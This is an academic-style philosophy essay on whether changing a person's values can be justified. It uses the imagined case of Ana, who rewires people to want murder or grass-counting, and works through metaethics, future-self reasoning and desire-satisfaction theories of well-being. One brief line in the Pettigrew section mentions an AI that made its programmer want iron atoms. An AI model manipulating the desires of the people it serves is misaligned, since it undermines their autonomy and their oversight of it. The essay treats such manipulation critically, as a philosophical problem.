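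In a comment on *The Meaning of Right*, the economist Robin Hanson says the part about arguments is ambiguous. It could mean arguments that would sway us to *act*, in which case morality is what we would want if we had thought everything through. Or it could mean arguments that would get us to agree that an act is "moral", whether or not we then did it. In that case, Hanson says, we still need to know what we would be agreeing to.

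This matters because Ana could separate people's moral beliefs from their motives. She could make everyone murder cheerfully while still believing that murder is immoral. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) starts from a related puzzle. Moral judgements seem to express beliefs, but they also seem to come with some motive to act, and motives seem to require desires. It is hard to see how a belief alone could guarantee a desire.

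Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that we need a separate word for the part of our values that concerns other people and that we expect others to share to some extent. Our other values sometimes outweigh this part, so someone can judge by it that she should give her savings to famine relief and still keep the money. This explains how people can fail to do what they think is right. But it also makes expected agreement part of what distinguishes moral values from others, and on the rewired Earth everyone can expect agreement about murder.

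### The murderers can fix the word too

The rewired people can follow the same four steps. They put their actual values in the first blank, leave them there, and conclude that murder is right. They can also say that murder would still be right if someone slipped them all a pill that made them peaceful.

Several of Yudkowsky's readers raised this symmetry objection. One asked what claim any person or group could have to be closer to the correct rule. Another asked about the Nazis, who may have shared our rule and been mistaken about what it implied. But if they correctly followed a different rule, we want to say that their rule was *worse*, which requires a standard for comparing the two. If we use our own rule as the standard, they can do the same with theirs.

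In his 1989 symposium paper *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (2009) defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then has to say which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. One worry is that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been very different. Lewis considers fixing the definition to the dispositions we actually have, but he thinks this only makes the worry harder to express. If people had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, they could have fixed the word "value" to their own dispositions in the same way, and they would have been telling the truth when they called seasickness a value.

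A defender of the repair can reply that the rewired people would mean something else by "right." When they call murder right, they are applying their own rule, perhaps correctly. They haven't shown that murder is right in *our* sense, and they would agree that it isn't if they understood our question. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky similarly says that two imaginary machines, one built to make as many paperclips as possible and the other to make pencils, do different things but don't disagree about anything.

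The essay responds to the philosopher Richard Chappell, who had objected that Yudkowsky's analysis turns moral disagreement into talking past one another. When Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't, they disagree. But if each is talking about their own rule, both could be right, and they would have nothing to argue about. Since moral disagreement does exist, Chappell concludes that Yudkowsky is analysing something other than morality.

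Yudkowsky answers that people can be wrong about their own rules. Bob may be misinformed about fetuses, or he may still be influenced by a religious upbringing that he no longer accepts as a good guide. Most humans are also similar enough that Bob and Sally can reasonably assume they are asking the same question until they learn otherwise. This is a good account of most arguments about abortion. But Chappell replied that he meant a case in which the two rules really differ and no argument would change either person's mind. He thinks Bob and Sally disagree even then, and that a theory that denies this has a serious problem.

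The rewired world is such a case, because Ana has removed the similarity on the point in dispute. Suppose that only Ben has had the surgery and that he keeps a diary. On Monday he writes, "Killing is always wrong." On Tuesday he reads this, crosses it out and writes, "No, it isn't." If each entry is about the values he had when he wrote it, the two are compatible and he had no reason to cross anything out. That is hard to believe, because he remembers what he meant on Monday and now rejects it.

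Expressivists can explain the crossing-out. They think calling murder wrong mainly expresses opposition to it rather than describing anyone's values. If one passenger wants the train window open and another wants it shut, they are in conflict even though neither has said anything false, and Ben's two entries conflict in a similar way. An expressivist can also oppose murder in an imagined world where everybody, including her, favours it. But people who favour murder can express the opposite attitude just as consistently, so the symmetry remains.

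I think the repair achieves something. If Ana's Monday values are like ours, she can't tell herself on Monday night that murder will be right by morning, because it won't be right in any sense she gives the word on Monday. But the repair gives the people who wake up on Tuesday no reason not to murder. Arbital accepts this, and says that no moral argument would move a machine that cares only about paperclips. Realists have the same problem, since a moral fact won't stop anyone who neither notices it nor cares about it.

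### A coherent Caligula

The expressivist philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula gets his facts right and never contradicts himself. Gibbard was discussing Christine Korsgaard, who argues, following Kant, that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity. Very roughly, if Caligula thinks his aims are worth pursuing because he chose them, he is treating his own power to choose as a source of worth. Other people have the same power, so to be consistent he ought to value theirs too.

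If Korsgaard is right, Ana can't make murderers who are fully consistent. But Caligula could say that he values his own power of choice because it is *his*, and it isn't clear what he would be contradicting.

Korsgaard and Street are both constructivists. They think that truths about what we have reason to do depend on what follows from the standpoint of someone who values things, and not on facts that were there all along. But Street doesn't think that any particular values come with that standpoint. On her view, a person's reasons follow from that person's own values together with the ordinary facts. People can still make mistakes. A man who cares about his health above all and thinks he has no reason to give up smoking is wrong by his own standards. Caligula makes no such mistake, and in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", Street accepts that he would have reason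 to torture people. (The title refers to a relative of Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays.)

Part of her defence is that such a character, imagined in full, would be very unlike a real person. Real tyrants want admiration, worry about their children and believe false things about their enemies, so their cruelty usually conflicts with something else they care about. We can also say that Caligula has a reason without taking his side, since our own values give us excellent reasons to lock him up.

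Perfectly coherent tyrants are rare partly because nobody designs them, so their rarity is less reassuring once Ana can remove whichever of Ben's values conflict with killing. If she leaves some of them in place, such as his love for his sister and his enjoyment of choir practice, Street can tell him that he has reasons to spare his sister and the other singers. If he thinks it through, he may find that most of what he enjoys depends on other people being alive. But if Ana removes all the conflicting values, Street has nothing left to appeal to. So on Street's view, whether the rewired people have most reason to murder depends on how thoroughly Ana rewrites their values.

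### What would they want after thinking it over?

Other philosophers appeal to the values people would have if they knew more and had reflected properly. Harsanyi's true preferences are of this kind, as are the values in Hanson's first reading of Yudkowsky. In an example from Arbital, a friend asks you for orange juice, but the refrigerator has only lemonade. You bring her the lemonade because you think she would ask for it if she knew what you know.

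Arbital lists three ways to improve someone's thinking: giving them more knowledge, more time to consider arguments, or a better understanding of themselves (perhaps with more self-control). A person who wants revenge on another family might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to a society. Someone who wants to ban green shoes might change his mind if he saw how much of that wish came from bitterness towards the people who wear them.

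After a thorough rewiring, more knowledge won't help Ben much, since he already knows what death is and what it does to a family. More time for arguments might help, but only if some argument moves him. He can follow the argument that his victims want to live as much as he does, but he doesn't see it as a reason not to kill them. Yudkowsky says that the rule our values supply includes what counts as an argument, so Ana has changed how Ben reflects as well as the values he starts from.

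Better self-understanding looks more promising, because Ben would learn that Ana put the desire there. Whether this bothers him depends on which of his other attitudes she left intact. If he still hates other people choosing his aims for him, he may turn against the new desire, much as Bob might disown the influence of his upbringing. If Ana removed that attitude too, he will find the surgery interesting but keep the desire.

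The starting point wouldn't matter if reflection brought everybody to the same place. Suppose we score people from 0 to 100 by how strongly they favour killing, with us at 0 and the rewired people at 100, and each round of reflection moves people halfway towards their final view. If everyone is heading for 10, we are at 5 after one round and they are at 55. After five rounds the gap is about 3 and still shrinking. But if our standards lead us to 10 and theirs lead them to 90, the gap never falls below 80, however long everyone reflects.

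Some philosophers, including Michael Smith, have argued that fully rational people would converge on the same values. Chappell similarly thinks that morality involves standards shared by all fully reasonable agents, though he doubts that any procedure we could specify would get everyone to accept them. Yudkowsky expects a good deal of convergence among humans because their brains are so alike, but that gives no reason to expect it from people whose brains Ana has redesigned. If she rewires one person, we could notice that his considered values are far from everyone else's, but we couldn't make that comparison if she rewires everybody.

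We could idealise the values that people had *before* the surgery. Arbital takes a similar approach, fixing "right" to what the speaker's present mind would reach on reflection, not what an altered mind would reach. The engineered murderers then can't justify murder by appealing to their new values. But always using the earlier values gives the wrong answer when Ana makes murderers peaceful, unless reflection would have made them peaceful anyway. So we can't choose which values to idealise based only on when people held them. We also have to judge what those values favour, and we will use our own values to do so.

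## Do the values a person will hold later bear on a choice made now?

People often act now to satisfy wants they don't have yet. Someone who has just eaten a large lunch buys food for supper, and a student who finds old age boring pays into a pension. If future wants can count in this way, then perhaps on Monday night Ana can treat what Ben will want on Tuesday as a reason to rewire him.

### Preparing for wants that are on their way

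Thomas Nagel argued for counting future wants in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). If you will be in Rome in six weeks and will have a reason to speak Italian then, you have a reason to start learning it now, even if you feel no desire to. Nagel thought that someone who denied this would be failing to treat the later parts of their life as no less real than the present. He also noticed an odd result of counting only present desires. A person could have good reason to do something today while knowing that they will have good reason to undo it tomorrow, so they would also have reason today to make it hard to undo.

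Parfit later made a similar argument about agony, and Shemmer surveys the debate that followed. Nearly everyone agrees that a person in agony has a reason to stop it. Suppose you know you will be in agony next year unless you act today, but you don't care about next year. Parfit thinks you still have a reason to act. He also thinks subjectivists can't explain this, because they say your reasons come from your desires, and you won't want to escape the agony until next year.

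These examples are persuasive partly because nobody's values change in them. The traveller wants to be understood in Rome just as she does at home. Nagel also considered a man who values risk, spontaneity and strong emotions, and who expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. Nagel allowed that the man might treat both sets of concerns as preferences, rather like tastes in food, and put some money aside for his older self. He also allowed that the man might be so convinced his future values are worthless that he gives them no claim on him now.

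On Monday, Ben could act to help or hinder what he expects to want later. If he learned that he would wake up wanting to count grass, he might leave out a warm coat and a notebook, but he would hide the knives if he learned that he would want to kill people.

The coat and notebook are preparations for a want that will arise anyway, like making up the spare bed for a guest who is already coming. So even these don't give Ana a reason to create a new want by rewiring him.

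### What can a subjectivist say?

David Sobel is a subjectivist who agrees with Parfit about agony. He proposes a transfer principle, under which you have a reason now to help yourself get something later if you will have a reason to get it then. He compares this to the ordinary rule that a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take the means to it. He thinks both rules take a reason that comes from what you care about and apply it where it will be useful, rather than creating a reason from nothing.

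Shemmer objects that this assumes what Sobel needs to prove, namely that your future concerns already count among the concerns you should serve today. Sobel replies that you are the same person throughout your life. Shemmer points out that your birthday ten years from now is also yours, but you don't have to celebrate it this year. It also seems that a person doesn't always have to serve wants they will have later. Shemmer imagines that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live only to make money, and he doesn't see why he should start helping his future self get rich.

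The murder case makes Sobel's principle harder to accept. If Ben will have a reason on Tuesday to kill, the principle implies that he has a reason on Monday to leave the knives where he can find them. He may have much stronger reasons to hide them, but it is difficult to believe that he has any reason to leave them out.

Sharon Street, like most subjectivists, counts only present desires as basic sources of reasons. She explains Parfit's example by saying that almost everyone cares now about being in agony later, and that a person who doesn't is so hard to imagine that we assume nobody could lack a reason to avoid that agony.

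People often think they should look after their future health even when they would much rather not. One explanation is that they have adopted a policy to protect themselves from temptation. Shemmer gives the example of someone who decides never to drink more than two glasses of wine with friends. The policy works as long as he doesn't reconsider it. If the conversation turns to drinking policies and he has plenty of time to think, he has to judge the policy by what he wants at that moment, and he may want a third glass.

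Shemmer suggests giving some policies a protected status, like a constitution that ordinary majorities can't amend. His example is Ilya, who is 20 and about to go on a road trip. Ilya knows that friends in a car can make a driver forget how much he cares about not crashing. He decides in advance to treat his future suffering as an important reason, and to give little weight to any contrary opinion he forms while driving. On Shemmer's view, Ilya's reasons still come from what he cares about now. The protection is justified because temptation and social pressure will distort his view of what he cares about.

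This is a good account of Ilya, but it gives Ben's later values no such role. Ben neglects the grass on Monday because he doesn't care about it at all, not because his friends have distracted him from how much he loves it.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

Ana might say that Ben will be glad afterwards. People often use this kind of argument on themselves, and Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when it works. She begins with an evening when she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work, which seems like excellent reasoning.

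She then imagines parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. They can choose a cochlear implant, which would let him hear fairly well and learn to speak. Without it, he will probably become a happy deaf adult. Deafness will have shaped his friendships and his character, and his parents will love him as he is and won't wish he had become somebody completely different. So if they leave him deaf, they'll be glad they did, and by the same reasoning as before, that is what they should do.

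Harman thinks the parents should choose the implant, though she knows many deaf people disagree. In her less disputed example, a fourteen-year-old girl is wondering whether to have a baby now. The girl knows she would love the child and be glad it existed, but Harman thinks she should still wait.

Harman accepts that the mother's later gladness is reasonable and involves no deception. The mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still prefer the life that has her child in it. So if the reasoning fails, it must fail at the step from the later preference to the earlier choice.

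Harman suggests that people who take this step may be relying on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will prefer it in the future, that this preference will be reasonable, and that she will then be no worse placed than she is now to know the facts or judge what is valuable.

A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible. If you know that tomorrow you will have seen the X-ray and will reasonably believe that your wrist is broken, you may as well believe it today. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and the truth is the same on both days, so you can treat your better-informed future self as an expert. But reasonable preferences can change without anyone learning anything, because we come to love new people. After the birth, the young mother's love for her child makes it reasonable for her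 to prefer that the child exists. Before conception there is no child for her to love, so she can't reasonably adopt that preference in advance.

If the girl waits, she will have a different child in her twenties, whom Harman calls Tommy. She will love Tommy and be glad she waited. The same reasoning therefore implies both that she should have a baby now and that she should wait. These can't both be right, so something is wrong with the reasoning.

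Harman also rejects the conclusion that the girl can't go wrong since she'll be happy with either choice. The girl's life will go so much better if she waits that having a baby now would be unreasonable, however she feels later.

How glad a person would later be about a choice is a poor guide to whether she should make it. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is only just managing. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary has the child, she will find it unbearable to think of them not existing, but if she doesn't, she will only be mildly satisfied that she was sensible. Her feelings differ in strength because love produces stronger feelings than prudence does.

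In the case of the unfinished paper, Harman thinks that working really was the better option, and that this is both why she would be glad and why she should work. Her future gladness was *evidence* that she should work, and it didn't make it true. The evidence can fail, and she gives a partial list of what defeats it:

- The gladness would be unreasonable.
- It would come from misleading evidence.
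- It would come from love for and attachment to someone.
- It would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

If Ben is glad on Tuesday that he can now kill people, most of us will say his gladness is unreasonable. If he is glad to be counting grass, the last item on the list is more relevant, because he can't identify with the man who used to care about his friends and so doesn't miss being him. Even if Reflection for Desires were true, Ana would have to show that Tuesday's Ben was no worse a judge of what is valuable than he was before, and she can't show that by asking him.

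Harman also discusses a suggestion from the philosopher Caspar Hare that perhaps you can't justify a choice by appealing to a preference you will have only if you make that choice. If she had gone to the film, she would presumably have wished that she had worked, so the preference for working would have existed either way. But Ben won't prefer to have been rewired unless Ana rewires him.

Harman doubts that this explains every failure. Some people might reasonably prefer not to have done the right thing, whether or not they did it. Such a person could argue, "If I refrain, I'll be glad I refrained," and the argument would be bad even though her preference didn't depend on her choice. The suggestion may also exclude too much. A girl who takes up the violin might come to love music only because she took it up, and that love seems to be part of the point of the lessons. Her parents could answer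 that music was worth loving anyway. To give the same answer, Ana would have to argue that counting grass is worth loving anyway.

### Can someone know what they are choosing?

Ben might also have no idea on Monday what his new life would be like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach a person something they couldn't have learned in any other way, such as seeing red after a life without colour. Some of these experiences also change what the person cares about most. Her examples include becoming a parent and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire.

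Paul thinks people usually make big decisions by imagining how each option would feel. But people can't imagine a transformative experience before having it, so they can't tell how good it would be for them. They also have to decide whether to go by their current preferences or the ones the experience would give them. She concludes that people can't choose such experiences rationally in the usual way.

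Harman (2015) disagrees in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*. She says she knew a good deal about parenthood before she had a child, because she had a much younger sister and had watched a close friend with a baby. Even if she hadn't known this, she could have asked people. She imagines a mysterious box that gives everyone who opens it a new and indescribable experience. They all say it was wonderful, they don't seem deluded, and their lives seem more fulfilling than before. Harman argues that it would be rational to open the box based on what they say.

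Suppose Ana has already rewired 500 other people and every one of them recommends it. Harman warns that a parent may say parenthood made her life better when all she knows is that she is glad to have her child. Harman suggests asking people what their judgement rests on. A parent might describe things that her childless friends can also recognise as good, such as a close and lasting relationship. The 500 will say how satisfying it is to finish a lawn. This helps someone who already cares about lawns, but Ben is deciding whether to become such a person.

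Paul's own solution is to ask whether you want to *discover* what the new life is like and who you would become. Ben can answer that question on Monday, but his answer depends on whether he is curious now, so his later values don't help decide it.

### Averaging over a life

Richard Pettigrew gives later values a more direct role. In the preface to *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he writes that he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. Adopting would leave him less time for his friends, which he would dislike given his present values. But he has watched friends become parents and come to value time with their children more, so he doesn't know whether to decide by his present values or by those he might have as a parent.

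He suggests thinking of a person as something like a company, made up of the selves who exist at different times. The present self is the chief executive and makes the decisions, but has to make them on behalf of the whole company. In making a decision, the present self should:

1. use its own present beliefs about what is likely to happen;
2. for each option, find out how highly each past, present and future self would rate the result;
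3. take a weighted average of these ratings, with some selves counting for more than others;
4. choose the option with the highest expected average.

Suppose that we consider only two of Ben's selves, the present one and a later one. The ratings for the harmless version might look like this:

| | Present self's rating | Later self's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Ben alone | 5 | 5 |
| Rewrite his values | −10 | 20 |

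Let *w* be the weight of the present self and 1 − *w* the weight of the later self. Leaving Ben alone scores 5 whatever *w* is. Rewriting him scores −10*w* + 20(1 − *w*), or 20 − 30*w*, which is more than 5 when the present self has less than half of the weight (*w* < 0.5).

The later self in the second row is a different Ben from the first row's, which matters for Pettigrew's objection to "I'll be glad I did it". Suppose the rewired Ben rates his new life at 20 and thinks his old life would have been worth −50. He is glad that Ana rewired him, by a margin of 70 points. Pettigrew says this margin is irrelevant. Under his rule, we compare the 20 that the rewired Ben gives to the rewired life with the 5 that an unchanged Ben would have given to the unchanged one. So Ana gains nothing by making Ben despise his past.

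The same point helps with choices people will regret either way. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she'll wish she hadn't. If she doesn't, she'll keep her present standards and wish she had. Each regret is about the option she didn't take, so neither enters the calculation.

### Can Ana rig the average?

Ana can't gain by making Ben hate his old life, but she can gain by making him love the new one. If she engineers a later self who rates the new life at 100, rewriting scores 100 − 110*w*, and is now the better option whenever *w* is below 95/110, or about 0.86. If he rates it at 1,000, rewriting is better whenever *w* is below about 0.985. Unless the present self has all the weight, a high enough rating by the later self will always favor rewriting.

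But she can't get a higher rating just by writing down a bigger number. Pettigrew explains that to measure someone's preferences, we can assign any two numbers to the best and worst outcomes, then use the gambles the person would accept to place everything else between them. Doubling all the numbers would describe the same preferences, so we need a common scale to compare Monday's ratings with Tuesday's. One option he considers is the Zero-One Rule, which gives every self's worst outcome a zero and best outcome a one.

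A rule like that limits what Ana can achieve. If no self could rate anything above 20, the threshold in our example would stay at 0.5. But she could still reach that limit by giving Ben wants that are easy to satisfy, as the AI did when it made its programmer want iron atoms. The rule also treats someone who hardly cares about anything as if he cared as much as everyone else.

Pettigrew's account of the weights gives Ben more protection. He suggests that the weight of another self should depend on how closely it is connected to the present one. He considers three kinds of connection: one self may benefit from the other's sacrifices, they may share memories, beliefs and ways of thinking, and they may share values. If Ana replaces most of what Ben cares about, his later self will share few of his present values and should therefore count for less.

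Suppose that the later self's weight drops to 0.1 as a result. If he rates his new life at 100, rewriting scores −9 + 10 = 1, which is less than 5. Ana would need a rating above 140, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100. So the two limits together can stop her even when neither would alone.

Ana could get around this by leaving Ben's memories, beliefs and habits of thought untouched, which would keep the later Ben's weight up. She could also change him a little each night. Suppose tonight's change is worth 4 to the present Ben, who has a weight of 0.6, and 7 to tomorrow's Ben, who is similar enough to get a weight of 0.4. The change scores 2.4 + 2.8 = 5.2, just above 5. Tomorrow's Ben might accept another small change for the same reason, and so on until he is counting grass. Monday's Ben could refuse if he saw the whole plan, but Ana might not show it to him.

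The length of Ben's life could also support her case. Pettigrew's average includes the values a person has at each time, and Ben may have forty years ahead of him. If we count one self for each year and give each future self a twentieth of the present self's weight, the future selves together have twice its weight. The present self then has a third of the total, and the average favours rewriting even with the original rating of 20.

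Weighting future selves by shared values protects whatever values a person starts with. It would let Ben avoid these problems by giving no weight to any future self whose values he finds alien, but it would also let a murderous Ben ignore the peaceful self he might wake up as.

A simpler problem for Ana is that Pettigrew's rule tells a present self how to decide on behalf of the person it belongs to, and Ana isn't one of Ben's selves. If the average favoured rewriting, that might give Ben a reason to ask for it, but it wouldn't give Ana the authority to decide for him. Dana Howard has written about further difficulties with using "You'll be glad I did it" to justify deciding for someone else. Pettigrew (2021) says in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy.

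Pettigrew has met a milder version of Ana's argument in work on nudges, which are ways of steering people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised the worry that a nudge can lead someone into an experience that changes their values. The person may then judge the nudge legitimate, but only because it changed them. Pettigrew uses his averaging approach to look for a different test of when nudges are legitimate. If he is right to apply it there, a choice made for someone else will depend on how we set the weights, and the person doing the nudging shouldn't set them.

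### Should we defer to our great-grandchildren?

Whole societies change their values too. In a 2015 guest post on a philosophy blog, Regina Rini points out that temperance was a moral crusade in America a century ago and has almost disappeared since. Attitudes to interracial and same-sex relationships have reversed within living memory. She expects people in the future to disagree with us as well, though we can't know what about.

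One of Rini's readers argued that if morality is going to change, we have probably got it wrong, and that our biggest problem is how to stop doing wrong now. Rini replied that this isn't always so simple, because people may know that racial bias is wrong and still have little control over their unconscious biases. They might therefore hope to improve future people even if they can't improve themselves.

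Another problem with the reader's argument is that a change of opinion isn't always a correction. A temperance campaigner in 1915 who foresaw the beer coolers would have learned that her great-grandchildren were going to drink, but not whether they had found a flaw in her arguments or just liked beer. Someone in 1950 who foresaw that most people would accept interracial marriage could have asked why, and might have noticed that the usual objections to it were bad. But those objections were already bad in 1950, and the prediction only gave him a reason to look at them again.

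If you don't know which views will change, you can't do much more than become less confident. If you hold 100 moral opinions and expect better-informed people to reject 20 of them, you should be about 80% confident in a typical one, but you have no reason to give up any particular opinion. And if you expect people to change their minds for reasons unrelated to the truth, you have no reason to be less confident.

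We also have some influence over what later generations will think. Rini mentions the design of institutions and the possibility that gene editing could affect how readily people trust others or how strongly they prefer their own ethnic group. She sees a case for using this influence, since projects such as ending racism will take more than one generation and a head start might help. But we would have to be very confident that we were right. The people in control of the technology would probably be those who already benefit from the status quo, and their descendants might resent that someone else had influenced their values.

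If we shaped our descendants' values, we couldn't then cite their agreement as evidence that we had been right. A generation that cut down every forest could raise grandchildren who preferred car parks, but the grandchildren's approval would reflect their upbringing and be very little evidence about the value of forests.

What future people will want can still matter when we make plans that affect them. If the temperance campaigner knew that her great-grandchildren would drink, that gave her no reason to start drinking herself, but it might have given her a reason to hesitate before leaving money for a public hall on the condition that it never serve alcohol.

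## Is a person better off if given new wants that are then satisfied?

Ana might say that she rewrote Ben's values for his own good. He now wants to count grass, and there is plenty of it, so unlike most people he'll get what he wants almost every day for the rest of his life. If a good life is one in which people get what they want, she seems to have done him a favour.

### Parfit's drug

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a family of theories on which the best thing for someone is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. The simplest of these, which he calls summative theories, count each fulfilled desire in favour of a life and each unfulfilled one against it, in proportion to the desire's strength, and add up the results. Parfit gives an example that challenges these summative theories.

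Someone tells you they are about to make your life better by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you'll wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire won't be pleasant or painful in itself, but it will become very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour. You'll have a lifetime's supply, so you can always fulfil it at once. The injections won't be pleasant or painful either, and the rest of your day will go on as it does now.

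Parfit supposes that you wouldn't welcome being injected with an addictive drug that you then want every morning, and that you would always regret it. But your regret might be fairly mild, since the only real nuisance is having to carry the drug around. Suppose that satisfying each morning's desire counts for 10, and that your wish not to be an addict counts for 2 a day against it. Each day then adds 8, so after a year the injection has made you 2,920 points better off, which hardly anyone believes.

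The addict may be driven to take the injections without being attracted to them, and perhaps only attractions should count. But that wouldn't exclude Ben's want to count grass, because Ana can make him love doing it.

Parfit suggests counting only global desires, which are about one's life as a whole, or some part of it considered as a whole. You prefer a life without the addiction to a life with it, so the injection makes your life worse, however many mornings the craving is satisfied. The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that theories that equate well-being with satisfaction with one's life give the same verdicts as Parfit's global theory, and may be the same theory.

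The global theory gives the right answer about the drug because the drug doesn't change how you judge your life as a whole. You still wish you weren't an addict. But Ana could also rewrite what Ben wants from his life as a whole. If she does, he'll look back over it on Tuesday and prefer the part with the grass. Ben will then have had one global preference before the surgery and another after it, and the theory needs a way to choose between them.

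### Arneson's pill

In 2006 the philosopher Richard Arneson described a more thorough change. He imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would remove all these desires at once and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These are easy to get, so he would have a more satisfied life overall.

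Michael St. Jules, who has written about the ethics of changing people's attitudes, replaces television with a more respectable pursuit to test whether television is the problem. In his version, the pill makes Arneson want only to learn about the world. Arneson leaves Sam, gives up his career and spends his days happily reading about science. St. Jules stipulates that Arneson would be better off on every measure based on his own attitudes, including his pleasure and his judgement of his life as a whole, and nobody is deceiving him. This still seems terrible, at least if he doesn't want to take the pill.

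Rawls objected in 1982 that theories of this kind treat us as "bare persons", who are "ready to consider any new convictions and aims" and will even drop attachments and loyalties when this promises a more satisfied life. A bare person would keep Sam only until a better source of satisfaction came along, which is not how most of us think of our marriages.

Some people might be bare persons, though, and St. Jules doesn't object to this. If Arneson cares more about being satisfied than about Sam, he can take the pill. The argument concerns an Arneson who cares more about Sam. St. Jules thinks the pill would be worse for him, because it is worse by the attitudes he has now and would have kept without it. The pleasure of reading can't make up for this, since he would have the attitudes that favour the reading only if he took the pill.

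People often misjudge what is good for them, as when a child refuses to go to the dentist and neglects how she will feel about toothache. St. Jules argues that Arneson would not be making the same mistake about science by refusing the pill. The child will hate toothache whether or not she sees the dentist, so she is ignoring something she will care about either way. But if Arneson refuses the pill, he will never mind not having taken it.

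The wrongness of forcing pills on people can't be the whole explanation of our reaction, though I think it can be wrong to force someone to do even what would benefit them. Suppose Arneson is about to swallow the pill by accident. I'd expect his friends to try to knock it out of his hand. But if the pill benefits him, they should be pleased for him, just as they would be if he accidentally took a cure for his asthma. If instead the old life and the new one are too different to compare, they should be neither pleased nor sorry, and they have no reason *for his sake* to stop him.

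St. Jules connects his view with what he calls the Platinum Rule, under which we should treat others as they would have us treat them. Like the present-values view, the rule must specify a time. If we go by what Arneson wants when we act, we have to ignore changes in his wants that will happen anyway, such as those that come with age. If we go by what he'll want over his life if we do nothing, we get a strange result when he is about to eat the pill by accident, thinking it's a sweet. He would then spend his life wanting to read about science, so by those wants we should let him eat it.

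A less radical reply still adds up satisfied desires but counts more of them. In an example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, Faith, an air force pilot, can either become an astronaut, as she has long wanted, or take a pill that will make her want to remain a pilot. If the two desires are equally strong, satisfying either one counts the same, but surely she should become an astronaut. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, points out that a real Faith would want other things too. She'd probably want to keep the desires central to who she is, to live a meaningful life, and not to have her psychology changed artificially. Once we count these desires, becoming an astronaut is the better choice.

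This seems true of most people, and it may explain our reactions to the examples. But a hidden desire counts in the sum like any other, so a strong enough new want will outweigh it.

### Making wants satisfied and making satisfied wants

Brian Barry replied to Rawls in 1989 that one can think it good for people to get what they want without becoming a bare person. Rawls had assumed that the aim was to have as many satisfied desires as possible. Barry thought it more plausible that the good lies in satisfying the wants someone actually has. He borrowed the form of his view from population ethics, where Jan Narveson had said that he was in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Barry likewise favoured satisfying the desires people have and was neutral about creating new desires that would then be satisfied.

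Views of this type are called preference-affecting. Alexander Dietz, who defends neither side outright, calls them reactive and the opposing views proactive. A waiter who brings you the fish you ordered has done something for you. If he hypnotises you into wanting soup because the kitchen has made too much of it, and then brings it to you, it's less obvious that he has done something for you.

We can show the difference by scoring how well Ben's wants are satisfied. This assumes that we can measure his earlier and later wants on one scale, which is part of the trouble with weighing a present self against later ones. If Ana leaves him alone, his wants score 60. If she rewrites him, his old wants score −20, because he stops seeing his friends and never finishes the boat he was building, and his new want to count grass scores 100.

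A summative theory adds up the scores for all of Ben's wants, old and new. Rewriting him scores −20 + 100 = 80, compared with 60 for leaving him alone, so Ana has benefited him. A preference-affecting view might count only the wants that exist whichever choice she makes. That includes his old wants, which he already has on Monday night, but excludes the want to count grass, which he'll have only if she rewires him. On this view, rewriting scores −20 against 60, so Ana has harmed him badly.

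It also explains why we should stop Arneson from swallowing the pill that looks like a sweet. He already loves Sam when we decide whether to stop him, but he will love science articles only if he swallows the pill.

Some views that start from the wants "a person actually has" give a different result. Suppose we judge both of Ben's possible lives by whatever he actually ends up wanting. If Ana leaves him alone, he never wants to count grass, so the life he leads scores 60 and the rewired life scores −20. If she rewires him, he does want to count grass, and we have to judge his old life by that want too. Suppose that leaving the grass uncounted lowers that life's score by 100. The old life then scores 60 − 100 = −40, and the new one scores 80. So whichever she does, Ana can truthfully say afterwards that it was better for Ben than the alternative.

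*The Desire Machine*, a paper about a device that makes people want whatever happens, reports that Krister Bykvist endorsed another principle in 2006. Under that principle, one possible future is better for you than another if the self living it would want that life more than the other self would want theirs. If we read the scores for Ben's wants this way, the grass-counter wants his life at 100 and the unaltered Ben wants his at 60, so the principle again favors rewriting. We therefore need to ask more than how well each life fits the person living it.

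### Wants that have vanished

The −20 may look suspicious. By Tuesday Ben doesn't mind about the boat. Can it be bad for him that he never finishes it?

Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, gives the example of Gary, who at twenty-one loves Japanese culture and wants to live in Japan. By his late twenties he has lost all interest, though he has nothing against the place. When he is thirty, his company sends him there for two years. Choo thinks that living in Japan does nothing in itself for Gary's well-being, even though he once wanted to live there.

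Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, agrees about such cases, and quotes an example from the philosopher Richard Brandt. Brandt's six-year-old son has decided that he'd like to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller coaster ride. When he turns fifty, the people planning his party need to consider this only if he still wants to go. Heathwood concludes that if we no longer want something when we get it, getting it doesn't benefit us.

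Gary plausibly wanted to live in Japan only if he still felt like it, and the same goes for roller coasters. But suppose that on Monday Ben wants his sister to have company when she is old, whether or not he still cares about her by then. If Ana rewires him and his sister ends up alone, what he wanted on Monday hasn't happened. I still find it more natural to say that this is bad for his sister than that it's bad for the man in the park.

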